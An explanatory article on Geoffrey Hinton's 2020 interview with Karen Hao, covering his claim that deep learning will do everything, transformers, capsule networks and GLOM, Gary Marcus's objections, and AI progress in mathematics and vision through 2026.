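# Karen Hao's 2020 interview with Geoffrey Hinton on deep learning

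## What Hinton told Hao in 2020

On 20 October 2020 the journalist Karen Hao interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, at a conference run by the magazine MIT Technology Review. Two weeks later the magazine published an edited transcript, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), with a headline that quoted him as saying "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything".

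Hao covered AI for the magazine at the time. According to Science Friday's *Karen Hao*, she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI, which had built the language model GPT-3 earlier that year, and she later wrote a book about the company, *Empire of AI*.

Hinton owed much of his fame to his 2012 win in ImageNet, an annual competition for programs that recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. No team had reached 75% accuracy in the competition's first two years. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won by 10.8 percentage points using deep learning, and a year later nearly every team was using it. In 2019 he shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing".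 When Hao spoke to him, he was also a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, a post he held from 2013 to 2023 according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

### Networks, vectors and symbols

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a signal of its own. The network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. For each example, a formula measures how far the network's output was from the right one, and the training procedure changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning is machine learning with networks that have many layers of units between input and output.

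A vector is a list of numbers. Hinton uses the term for the activity of many units taken together, which can stand for a word, an object or a thought. *Deep Learning for AI*, a July 2021 article by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, gives the example of Tuesday and Thursday. If a network represents the two days by very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on whatever it computes next. As a result, much of what the network learns about one day carries over to the other without further teaching.

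Symbolic AI, the older rival to deep learning, stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by applying rules to them. In such a system, the symbol for Tuesday has no inner structure and gets its meaning from its stated relations to other symbols. A fact about Tuesday extends to Thursday only if some rule covers both.

### Half a sentence

MIT Technology Review (2020) held that year's EmTech MIT conference online and gave Hinton a half-hour session in the afternoon. In the session listing, *AI Tomorrow* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), the organisers wrote that deep learning had grown in power but had "yet to lead to deep understanding", and asked what the next major step would require. The published interview has seven questions and fewer than a thousand words, perhaps five minutes of talk. Hao's introduction ends with a notice that the text is "edited and condensed for clarity".

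The magazine changed the headline slightly within days. It called Hinton an "AI godfather" on the day of publication (Eponymous Pickle, *Deep Learning will do Everything?*, 2020) and had its present wording by 6 November (Scapin, *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton*, 2020). Both versions used the same quotation, which is only half of Hinton's sentence.

Hao said Hinton believed deep learning would be enough to replicate all of human intelligence, and asked what made him so sure. He answered that he did believe it would be able to do everything, but that "there's going to have to be quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". Hao then asked whether deep learning would approximate all human intelligence given those breakthroughs, and Hinton said yes. He does not say in the published text when he expects this to happen.

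### What counts as a breakthrough

Hinton's one example was the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating between languages. He credited it with deriving "really good vectors representing word meanings".

Many earlier translation networks read a sentence one word after another, which made it hard to connect words that stood far apart. A transformer compares all the words directly. It first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (512 numbers long in the basic version). From each vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a given word, the network compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It scales the results and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. The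 word's new vector is then the average of all the values, with those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Suppose the sentence contains "bank" and "river". If the query of "bank" matches the key of "river" well, the new vector for "bank" draws heavily on "river", and the layers above receive a vector closer to the riverside meaning of "bank" than to the financial one. The original design repeats this in six stacked layers, each running several such comparisons in parallel.

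The transformer is a good example of a conceptual advance because computing power alone does not explain its success. On a standard English-to-German test, Vaswani and colleagues' transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system in their comparison, a combination of several networks, scored 26.36 and took about three times as much computation to train.

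Hinton wanted "a bunch more" ideas of that kind, particularly about "how you get big vectors of neural activity to implement things like reason". He openly acknowledged this gap. In their 2021 article, Bengio and colleagues wrote that deep learning worked best on perception and other tasks people do without effort, and that its use for tasks needing a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy".

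In the published answer, Hinton does not describe the missing ideas or say how many would be needed. That makes the prediction difficult to refute, because if a sceptic points to a network's failure, a believer can reply that the breakthrough has not come yet. Most of the claim's content comes from what Hinton said later in the interview about symbols, which at least rules something out.

### A thousand times smaller than the brain

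New ideas were only part of what he asked for. "We also need a massive increase in scale," he told Hao, and he compared the brain with GPT-3, the largest language model of its type at the time. The brain has about 100 trillion parameters, "or synapses" (the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another), and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Hinton called the model a thousand times smaller. The division gives rather less:

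$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}{175{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 571$$

Hinton was rounding to the nearest power of ten, but the difference hardly matters to his point, which was that GPT-3 could write "pretty plausible-looking text" while still being tiny compared with the brain, and so had a lot of room to grow. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had about 117 times as many. Another increase by the same factor would give about 20 trillion, a fifth of Hinton's figure for the brain.

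The weak part of the comparison is that Hinton treats a synapse and a parameter as the same sort of thing. The only support for this in the interview is that both are connections whose strength changes with learning. If a synapse does more or less than one stored number, the ratio of 571 is a poor guide to how much a network has to grow.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, provided better evidence that size helps. The researchers trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them on more than two dozen sets of language tasks. They gave each version only an instruction or a handful of examples and left its parameters fixed. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. But the researchers argued that scaling up text prediction alone was "likely to hit limits", because such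 training does not distinguish important predictions from unimportant ones and gives a model no experience of the physical world. Hinton made a similar judgement in 2021, when he, Bengio and LeCun wrote of "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone could not overcome. The headline of Hao's interview therefore should not be taken to mean that he thought bigger networks would suffice.

Hao asked whether scale meant bigger networks or more data. Hinton said it meant both, but he qualified the need for more data by noting that people have a huge number of parameters for the amount of data they receive. He said neural networks do surprisingly well with little data and many parameters, "but people are even better".

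GPT-3, by contrast, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1.7 for each parameter. At that rate, a learner with 100 trillion parameters would train on roughly 170 trillion tokens, far more than any person reads or hears. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that even 300 billion tokens is far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. People also take in a great deal through sight and touch that a word count leaves out, so the comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Still, it suggests that the brain learns in some way that the networks of 2020 had not matched and that more data alone would not supply.

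### The drawer and the block

Hao said many researchers saw common sense as the next big capability to tackle, and Hinton agreed that it was one of the important ones. Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 had trouble with common-sense questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

Hinton then added a second item, motor control, and said that deep networks were getting good at it. He cited recent work at Google in which a system could open a drawer, take out a block and say in plain language what it was doing. He did not name the work, but a close match is *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020), from Google's robotics group. Lynch and Sermanet had people steer a simulated robot arm to play with objects on a virtual tabletop, with no set task. Other people then watched short clips of the play and wrote an instruction for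 each that would get the robot from the first frame to the last. Fewer than 1% of the recordings needed an instruction. For the rest, the final image of a clip served as the goal, and a single network learned to pursue both kinds of goal. After training, a person could type "open the drawer", then "now pick up the block", and the arm would do it.

In that experiment, though, the network takes in a person's instruction and puts out only movements. Hinton described a system that also says what it has done, and his argument depends on that report. He said that GPT-3 "must understand a lot" to write as it does, but that it is unclear how much. If a machine opens a drawer, takes out a block and then says that it has done so, he argued, "it's hard to say it doesn't understand what it's doing".

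This argument is reasonable, because GPT-3 connected words only with other words, whereas the robot's sentence matches something the robot did. How much the match proves depends on how the machine produces the sentence. An engineer could attach a recorded sentence to each of ten movements, and the reports would always be accurate, but no one would say the machine understood them. The argument is stronger if the system can describe actions and objects that were not in its training data, and Hinton did not say whether the Google system could.

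GPT-3's results didn't settle the question either. The model could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once, and it could do three-digit arithmetic. But it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

### Vectors instead of symbols

Hao next asked whether the brain really builds representations of the outside world. Hinton answered by describing an old dispute in cognitive science about what people manipulate when they picture an object rotating. According to Hinton, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn thought the mind moves pixels around in an array, while his opponents, who were closer to the symbolic AI of the day, thought it manipulates a structured description made of symbols.

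Hinton thought both sides had made the same mistake. Each had assumed that the brain represents things the way people do outside the head, either in pixels, as in pictures on a page or screen, or in symbols, as in writing. "What's inside the brain is these big vectors of neural activity," he said.

This argument explains why two theories were tempting but doesn't show that they are false. People may well have invented written symbols because something in their thinking already worked that way. Hinton also offered no finding about the brain in favour of vectors in the published text. His practical argument about Tuesday and Thursday supports vectors better, but it concerns what makes a machine learn well.

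When Hao pointed out that some researchers still believed in symbols, Hinton named a friend, Hector Levesque, who had done "great work" in that tradition, and called the approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try". His own guess was that symbols exist "out there in the external world" and that people "do internal operations on big vectors".

Hedged or not, Hinton's claim that deep learning will be able to do everything is the part of the interview that could be shown to be wrong. It would be wrong if machines could reach human-level reasoning only with symbols and rules built into them, however many breakthroughs deep learning had. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later attacked the claim on largely these grounds. Researchers in deep learning and symbolic AI disagree less about the goal. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues accepted that symbolic AI had aimed at the right abilities, including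 reasoning and recombining separate pieces of knowledge, and said they wanted networks that could do all of this with vectors.

### "Undermined in my contrarian views"

Hao ended by asking Hinton for his most contrarian view on the future of AI. He did not name one, joking that his trouble was that he held contrarian views and "then five years later, they're mainstream".

His own career went more slowly than that. When he began graduate work in Edinburgh in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute, as Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* recounts. Three years earlier, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons*, which proved how little a network with only an input and an output layer could do. Networks with more layers could in theory do much more, but nobody knew how to train them. MIT Technology Review credits Hinton with showing in 1986 that backpropagation could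 train them, by working backwards from the error at the output to find how much each connection contributed. The ImageNet victory came 26 years later.

He also told Hao that it was now hard to find people who disagreed with most of his views from the 1980s. By 2020 that was fair for the view that networks with many layers can learn useful things. But that doesn't mean the field accepted the much larger claim in the headline, and he and Hao had just been discussing people who didn't accept it.

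The published interview does not discuss danger from AI. The subject was relevant to the conversation, since Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper included a short section on disinformation, phishing and other misuse. The interview also does not mention capsule networks, a design in which groups of units represent objects and their parts. In *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* (Smith, 2021), Hinton talked about them as part of his 2020 work. Hao condensed the interview for print, so these omissions do not show whether she and Hinton discussed either topic.

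## Hinton's research on representing objects without symbols, 2017–2021

By the time Hinton told Hao that the brain works with "big vectors", he had spent several years trying to use vectors, rather than the usual symbols, to record that a nose is part of a face and a face is part of a person. A part-whole hierarchy describes a thing in this way, as parts made of smaller parts. Hinton's interest in such hierarchies goes back to the dispute about mental images that he described to Hao, in which he had taken a side.

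### A cube on its corner

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) compared a mental image to a display that a computer program draws on a screen. In one of Kosslyn's experiments, people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it. They then pictured the map, focused on one object and pressed a button once they had mentally scanned across to another. They took longer when the objects were farther apart on the map. A second group also pictured the map but only had to decide whether the named object was on it, without necessarily consulting the image, and distance did not affect how long they took. Kosslyn and his colleagues took this as evidence that images preserve distance, as pictures do.

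Kosslyn's opponents believed in structural descriptions, which are lists of parts and the relations between them ("the hut is left of the tree"). Hinton told Hao that Kosslyn's side believed in "an array of pixels", which is a little unfair. Kosslyn and colleagues thought the mind generates mental images from more abstract information in long-term memory, and they accepted that images could not be the only form of memory.

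That same year, Hinton took a position much closer to the other side in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (1979). He asked more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, to imagine a wire cube on a table, then tilt it until it stood on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. They held a fingertip where the top corner would be and pointed to the remaining corners with the other hand. Only one person got it right. The six remaining corners form a zigzag ring, alternately one third and two thirds of the way up, but most people assumed there were four, and many placed them in a level square halfway up.

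Anyone looking at a real wire cube can see at once that more than four corners are left. If a mental image were simply a picture, people should be able to turn it and see the same thing. Hinton proposed that they instead store the cube as two squares joined by upright edges that define its top and bottom. This description helps little once the cube stands on its corner, and people can't easily switch to a better one (two tripods joined by a ring).

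The evidence was informal, and not everyone accepted that mental images are so hard to reorganise. *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, a later psychology paper, cites demonstrations that people can find new patterns in images they have transformed. Decades later, Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) were still defending a picture-like format in *The Heterogeneity of Mental Representation*. Hinton said in 2020 that both sides were "equally wrong", but this was his opinion and not a settled result.

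In the interview that MIT Technology Review published, Hinton used the phrase "hierarchical, structural descriptions" for what the symbolic side believed in, yet he had argued for such descriptions himself in a 1979 paper. The two positions are compatible if he objected to symbols and not to structure. The descriptions in the 1979 paper included continuous numbers, such as the angle between an edge and the whole object. Imagining a rotation meant changing those numbers gradually while the structure stayed the same. He still lacked a way for a neural network to represent the structure itself.

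### What a vector can do in place of a symbol

In symbolic AI, a programmer can record once that mammals suckle their young and once that an elephant is a mammal, and the program can then use a rule to infer that elephants suckle their young. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) described how vectors could give the same result. If the first numbers in an animal's vector cover what is general about it and the later ones what is specific, all mammals have similar first numbers, and whatever the network learns to connect with those numbers applies to every mammal. Exceptions are easy to add, because the numbers that set penguins apart from other birds can acquire strong connections that override the general link between birds and flight.

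Vectors can also change with context, as the one for "bank" does next to "river" in a transformer. Hinton's later work used a simpler form of attention in which a word's own vector serves as query, key and value, and this makes it possible to do the sum by hand. Let the first number in a vector stand for a connection with water and the second for a connection with money. "Bank" could mean either, so it starts as (1, 1), and "river" is (2, 0). Multiplying entry by entry and adding, "bank" scores 2 against itself and 2 against "river". Equal scores give equal weights, so the new vector is

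$$\tfrac12(1,1)+\tfrac12(2,0)=(1.5,\;0.5)$$

If the same word had appeared next to "loan", which is at (0, 2), it would have become (0.5, 1.5). The network needs no separate symbols for the two senses and no rule for choosing between them. In a real transformer, each vector has hundreds of numbers or more, and training sets their values. A single number rarely has a meaning as clear as "water".

Hinton presumably kept calling the vectors big because their size matters. The average of two small vectors can often be mistaken for a third vector. This rarely happens with big vectors because, as Hinton pointed out, the average of two of them is much closer to each than to a random vector. A language model can therefore start with a single blended vector for "bank" and still recover either meaning later.

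### Capsules

Unlike a sentence, which is already divided into words, a photograph of a face has no marks showing where the nose ends and the cheek begins. The standard design for images in 2017 was the convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors at every position. This lets it recognise a nose anywhere in the picture, but it needs many examples to learn how noses look from different angles.

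In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed an alternative that uses capsules, groups of units that each represent one object or part. Each capsule has a vector whose length gives the probability that the object or part is present and whose direction gives its properties, including its pose (position, size and orientation). Each part capsule predicts the pose of the whole it might belong to. For example, the place and angle of a nose imply the place and angle of a face. This relation between nose and face is the same from every viewpoint, so the network has to learn it only once.

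If several parts predict the same face, the face is probably there. The procedure that exploits this is called routing by agreement. Part $i$ has the vector $\mathbf u_i$. Multiplying it by a learned matrix $\mathbf W_{ij}$ gives its prediction for whole $j$, and the whole's vector $\mathbf v_j$ comes from a weighted sum of all the predictions:

$$\hat{\mathbf u}_{j|i}=\mathbf W_{ij}\mathbf u_i,\qquad \mathbf s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf u}_{j|i},\qquad \mathbf v_j=\frac{\|\mathbf s_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf s_j\|^2}\,\mathbf s_j$$

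The last formula keeps the direction of the sum and squeezes its length to below 1, so that it can serve as a probability. The weight $c_{ij}$ is the share of part $i$'s output that goes to whole $j$, and each part's shares add up to 1. They depend on a running score $b_{ij}$, which starts at zero and rises when the part's prediction matches the whole's vector:

$$b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat{\mathbf u}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf v_j,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}$$

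Take an eye, a mouth and a nose, and two possible wholes, a face and a teapot. The eye and the mouth both predict an upright face, (0, 2). The nose predicts an upside-down one, (0, −2). All the scores are zero at first, so each part sends half of its output to the face:

$$\mathbf s=\tfrac12\big[(0,2)+(0,2)+(0,-2)\big]=(0,1),\qquad \mathbf v=\tfrac{1}{1+1}(0,1)=(0,\,0.5)$$

The eye and the mouth each score 2 × 0.5 = 1 for agreement with this result, and the nose scores −1. If the three predictions for the teapot point in evenly spaced directions, they cancel out and the teapot's scores stay at zero. The share that the eye and the mouth each send to the face then rises from 0.5 to $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$, and the nose's share falls to about 0.27. On the next pass, the sum for the face is about (0, 2.4), and its vector has a length of 0.85 instead of 0.5. This length indicates a fairly high probability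 of an upright face, and the nose now has little effect on the result.

Sabour and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network, with three rounds of routing, misclassified 0.25% of the digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. A more telling test used pairs of digits printed on top of each other, where the boxes around the two digits overlapped by 80% on average. The capsule network's error rate was 5.2%, and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. With only one round of routing, which leaves every share equal, the capsule network's error rate was 7.5%, so most of the advantage came from the agreement procedure. In a test on slightly distorted digits of a kind absent from the training images, a capsule network classified 79% correctly, compared with 66% for a convolutional network.

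Capsule networks did less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as convolutional networks had when researchers first tried them on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the backgrounds. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in the image, and the backgrounds vary too much for that.

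Ambiguous parts also caused difficulty. A circle might be a left eye or a right eye, and it has no orientation, so its prediction for the face is bound to be vague. Routing can change how much that prediction counts but not the prediction itself. In 2019 Adam Kosiorek, Sabour, Yee Whye Teh and Hinton addressed this problem with stacked capsule autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a more compact description, so it needs no labels. In Hinton's later description of the design, the parts first exchange information through a form of transformer, which can settle what they are before they activate a whole. Each whole also has a vector for its deformation, which adjusts where its parts should be, so a smiling face and a frowning face can share one capsule.

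### GLOM

All these models set aside a group of units in advance for every type of part in every region of the image. Hinton came to see this as their basic weakness. He gave the example of a car headlight that looks like an eye. If one capsule covers both, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If each has its own capsule, what the network learns about how one fits into its whole can't be used for the other. A conventional program avoids the problem by setting aside new memory for each object it finds. A brain can't do that, because what a neuron does depends on its connections, and those can't change completely in a fraction of a second.

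In February 2021, four months after the interview, Hinton proposed GLOM (from the slang "glom together"). It divides an image into small patches and gives each patch a column, a stack of vectors at about five levels. A column over a nostril might hold separate vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All the columns use the same networks, so any column can represent anything.

The vectors settle over a series of steps. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of four things: its own previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. The last of these uses the simple form of attention from the "bank" example. The weight that column $x$ gives to column $y$ is in proportion to

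$$\exp(\beta\,L_x\cdot L_y)$$

where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two columns' vectors at that level and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weighting favours similar vectors. The network then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. Columns that already resemble each other therefore pull each other closer, and Hinton compared the result to echo chambers. Eventually, every column that the face covers should hold nearly the same vector at the face level. He called such a group an island. With invented two-number vectors, three columns might end up like this:

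| Level | Column over a nostril | Column over the tip of the nose | Column over the upper lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Part | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Sub-part | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) |

The top row has one island, which represents the face. The second row has two, which represent the nose and the mouth. Together the islands form a parse tree, a branching diagram that shows which parts belong to which whole. The whole that the nose belongs to is one level up in any of the nose's columns.

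Symbolic AI would represent the same face as a record in memory, with pointers to further records for the eyes, nose and mouth. The record's address is arbitrary and contains no information about faces. In a capsule network, a face capsule for that part of the image exists before any face appears. The network recognizes a face by activating that capsule and strengthening its links to the right parts. GLOM has no units reserved for faces. It represents the face as a pattern shared by many columns, and a similar face would produce a similar pattern.

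How far GLOM does away with symbols depends partly on how symbols are defined. Hinton wrote that GLOM "really does have structural descriptions" and that each node in the tree has its own address, though that address can vary continuously. An island that the rest of the network treats as a single thing functions much like a symbol. In practice, it differs from a symbol because it can blend two interpretations before the network settles on one, and because it carries information about what it represents.

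GLOM is also a theory of vision, whereas Hinton had said in the interview that the breakthroughs he most wanted concerned reasoning. His paper discusses reasoning only briefly. He believed that people reason mainly by analogy, which similar vectors make possible, and he mocked the idea of handing the harder thinking to a symbolic system. He compared it to a carmaker disparaging electric motors for fifty years and then agreeing to use them to inject the petrol. He offered no experiment to support this criticism.

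Hinton offered no experiments on GLOM. He wrote in the paper's opening sentence that it "does not describe a working system", and he admitted that the lack of one raised "serious credibility concerns".

### What became of capsules and GLOM

In October 2020, the month of the interview, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues published *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, which introduced a simpler approach to images, the vision transformer. They cut a picture into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and gave the vectors to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. The design has no capsules, poses or part-whole hierarchy, and with enough training images it competed with the best convolutional networks. Hinton cited it as one way to divide up an image for GLOM.

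In the same paper, Hinton wrote that capsules had achieved some successes on small datasets "with considerable effort" but had not scaled well to larger ones. He contrasted them with transformers and other practical ideas "which just want to work". He also withdrew one of the original arguments for capsules, which were supposed to keep information about position that convolutional networks throw away. He now considered that loss of information "only apparent".

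Part of the trouble is the amount of routing. The 2017 digit network has 1,152 part capsules and ten wholes, which makes 11,520 links to adjust for every image, each with a matrix of 128 weights. With the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the same layer would need over a million links and about 147 million weights. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, add that the routing gets noisier as information passes through more layers, and that the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, whom Hinton cites on the scaling problem, argued in *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that existing chips and software favour a few standard operations and run unusual designs such as capsules badly. If so, the poor results are weaker evidence against the idea, though better tools would not solve the problem of the headlight and the eye.

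GLOM has had a few small tests. In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a much simplified version with two levels. Each object, such as a face or a sheep, consisted of five ellipses and could be identified only by their arrangement. The network formed the islands that Hinton had predicted. It could correct an ellipse of the wrong size and, only when it used attention, separate two overlapping objects. In a test with twenty random shapes, its average squared error in describing the whole object was 0.000026, compared with 0.01 for a plain autoencoder with more than twice as many parameters.

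These are good results on an easy problem. The network received six numbers for each ellipse instead of pixels, and during training it was given the right answer for every object. It also did worse on objects at angles it had not trained on, although better viewpoint generalisation was one of the main reasons for wanting part-whole hierarchies. Culp and colleagues acknowledged that they still needed to compare it with a transformer, the most important comparison.

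Four years later, Modi and Rawat wrote that a full implementation of GLOM had "continued to remain elusive". Their own earlier attempt used a large pre-trained network as a teacher and assumed that a transformer's inner layers encode part-whole hierarchies, but that assumption turned out to be false. Their new system divides photographs of faces into eleven regions, such as the left eyebrow and the upper lip, and merges them over five levels until only face and background remain. They report that it works on faces that were not in its training data, but have left the measurements to a later paper. They chose the hierarchy themselves and trained the network on labels for all five levels. Hinton wanted a network that could work out a different hierarchy for each image, and their system does not show that this is possible, because it learns one fixed hierarchy for faces.

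## Objections to the claim and the evidence since, 2022–2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, made the best-known attack on Hinton's claim in March 2022. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, he quoted Hinton as saying that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything" and replied, "I seriously doubt it." He left out the half of Hinton's sentence about conceptual breakthroughs.

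The missing half matters because Marcus spent much of the essay arguing against people who thought more data and bigger networks would be enough. He cited tests of models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Hinton had not told Hao that scale would suffice, so this part of the essay barely applies to him. Their real disagreement was about symbols. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, and he thought Hinton had spent years trying to drive symbols out of the field. Hinton was polite about symbolic AI in the interview, but Marcus quoted him telling political leaders that investing more in it would be "a huge mistake".

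### Even numbers and cranberry juice

Marcus's case for symbols starts from algebra. If x = y + 2, anyone who knows the rule can work out x for any value of y, including one nobody has tried before. He believes neural networks learn something weaker, which works near their training examples but fails farther away.

In *'Not on the Best Path'*, Gary Marcus described to Hoffmann a simple demonstration from 1998. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, but showed them only even numbers. The networks could copy some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0 (6 is 110) and every odd number ends in 1 (7 is 111), so the networks were never trained to output a 1 in the last place. The test is a little unfair because "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end in 0" fit the examples equally well, though most people would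 guess the first rule.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a story in which someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 wrongly continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

Marcus also cited a 2021 contest for programs that play NetHack, an old dungeon-exploration game, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He suspected the symbolic program won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, which makes memorised sequences of moves useless.

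He had practical reasons for wanting hybrids too. Much of the world's knowledge is already in symbolic form, and it seemed foolish to make a machine relearn it all. Symbolic programs do arithmetic reliably, and people can inspect how they work. He also thought symbols were better at representing parts and wholes, the problem Hinton had tried to solve with capsules and GLOM.

### A list of things deep learning can't do

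Hinton answered on 1 June 2022 on *The Robot Brains Podcast*, hosted by the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel. According to Techlife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*, he said that anyone who thinks deep learning has hit a wall should list the things it can't do, and that deep learning would be doing them within five years. He was just as confident when he spoke to VentureBeat that year, calling recent progress "amazing".

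Marcus already had a list. He and Davis had just written one for a $100,000 bet that he had offered Elon Musk, who had said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) had not arrived by 2029. Marcus bet that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

- watch a film and say who the characters are and what motivates them
- read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of question
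- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions
- take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into symbols that a computer can check

Marcus (2022) explained in Fortune that an AI would have to pass at least three of the five to win. Musk did not take up the bet.

These are better tests than the cranberry juice example. Techlife reports an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who noted that Marcus had published a set of GPT-2's failures and that GPT-3 fixed them eight months later. Marcus answered that a newer model can get the old examples right and still have the same underlying weakness. That may be true, but then no single example can settle much either way.

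Hinton's record of predicting timelines is mixed. Marcus opened his Nautilus essay with Hinton's 2016 advice to "stop training radiologists now", which Hinton gave because he said deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 not one radiologist had lost their job to it.

### Reasoning

Hinton told Hao that he most wanted breakthroughs in reasoning, and the evidence has changed most in that area. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, is a useful comparison because AI systems approached it quite differently in 2024 and 2025. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

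In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof used a neural network to propose steps in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and Lean rejected any step that did not follow. AlphaGeometry 2 used a network to suggest extra lines and points for a diagram, and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. Marcus (2024) reasonably claimed the systems as support for his side in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* ("neurosymbolic" is another word for hybrid).

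A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Models did better without formal proof than they had with it the year before, which suggests that it wasn't what made Olympiad reasoning possible.

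By autumn 2026, models were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, a success rate of around 9%. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

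The last item on Marcus's list also looks close to being achieved, if it hasn't been already. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. Marcus asked for a system that could do this with any proof, and this is only one, though it would be hard to find a more demanding one.

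Mathematics suits AI because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often tell which. These results are weaker evidence about AI's reasoning on questions whose answers are harder to check, such as why a character in a film lied.

### Vision

Image models still made strange mistakes in 2022, although Marcus and Hinton had both expected perception to be the easy part for deep learning. Techlife describes how DeepMind's Gato captioned a picture of a baseball pitcher with three sentences, two of which mentioned players who were not in the picture. Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning "excels at perceptual classification" and that symbolic systems excel at inference. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun said something similar about perception in 2021.

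In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with questions about text. One likely explanation is that thinking longer doesn't help once a model has misread the picture.

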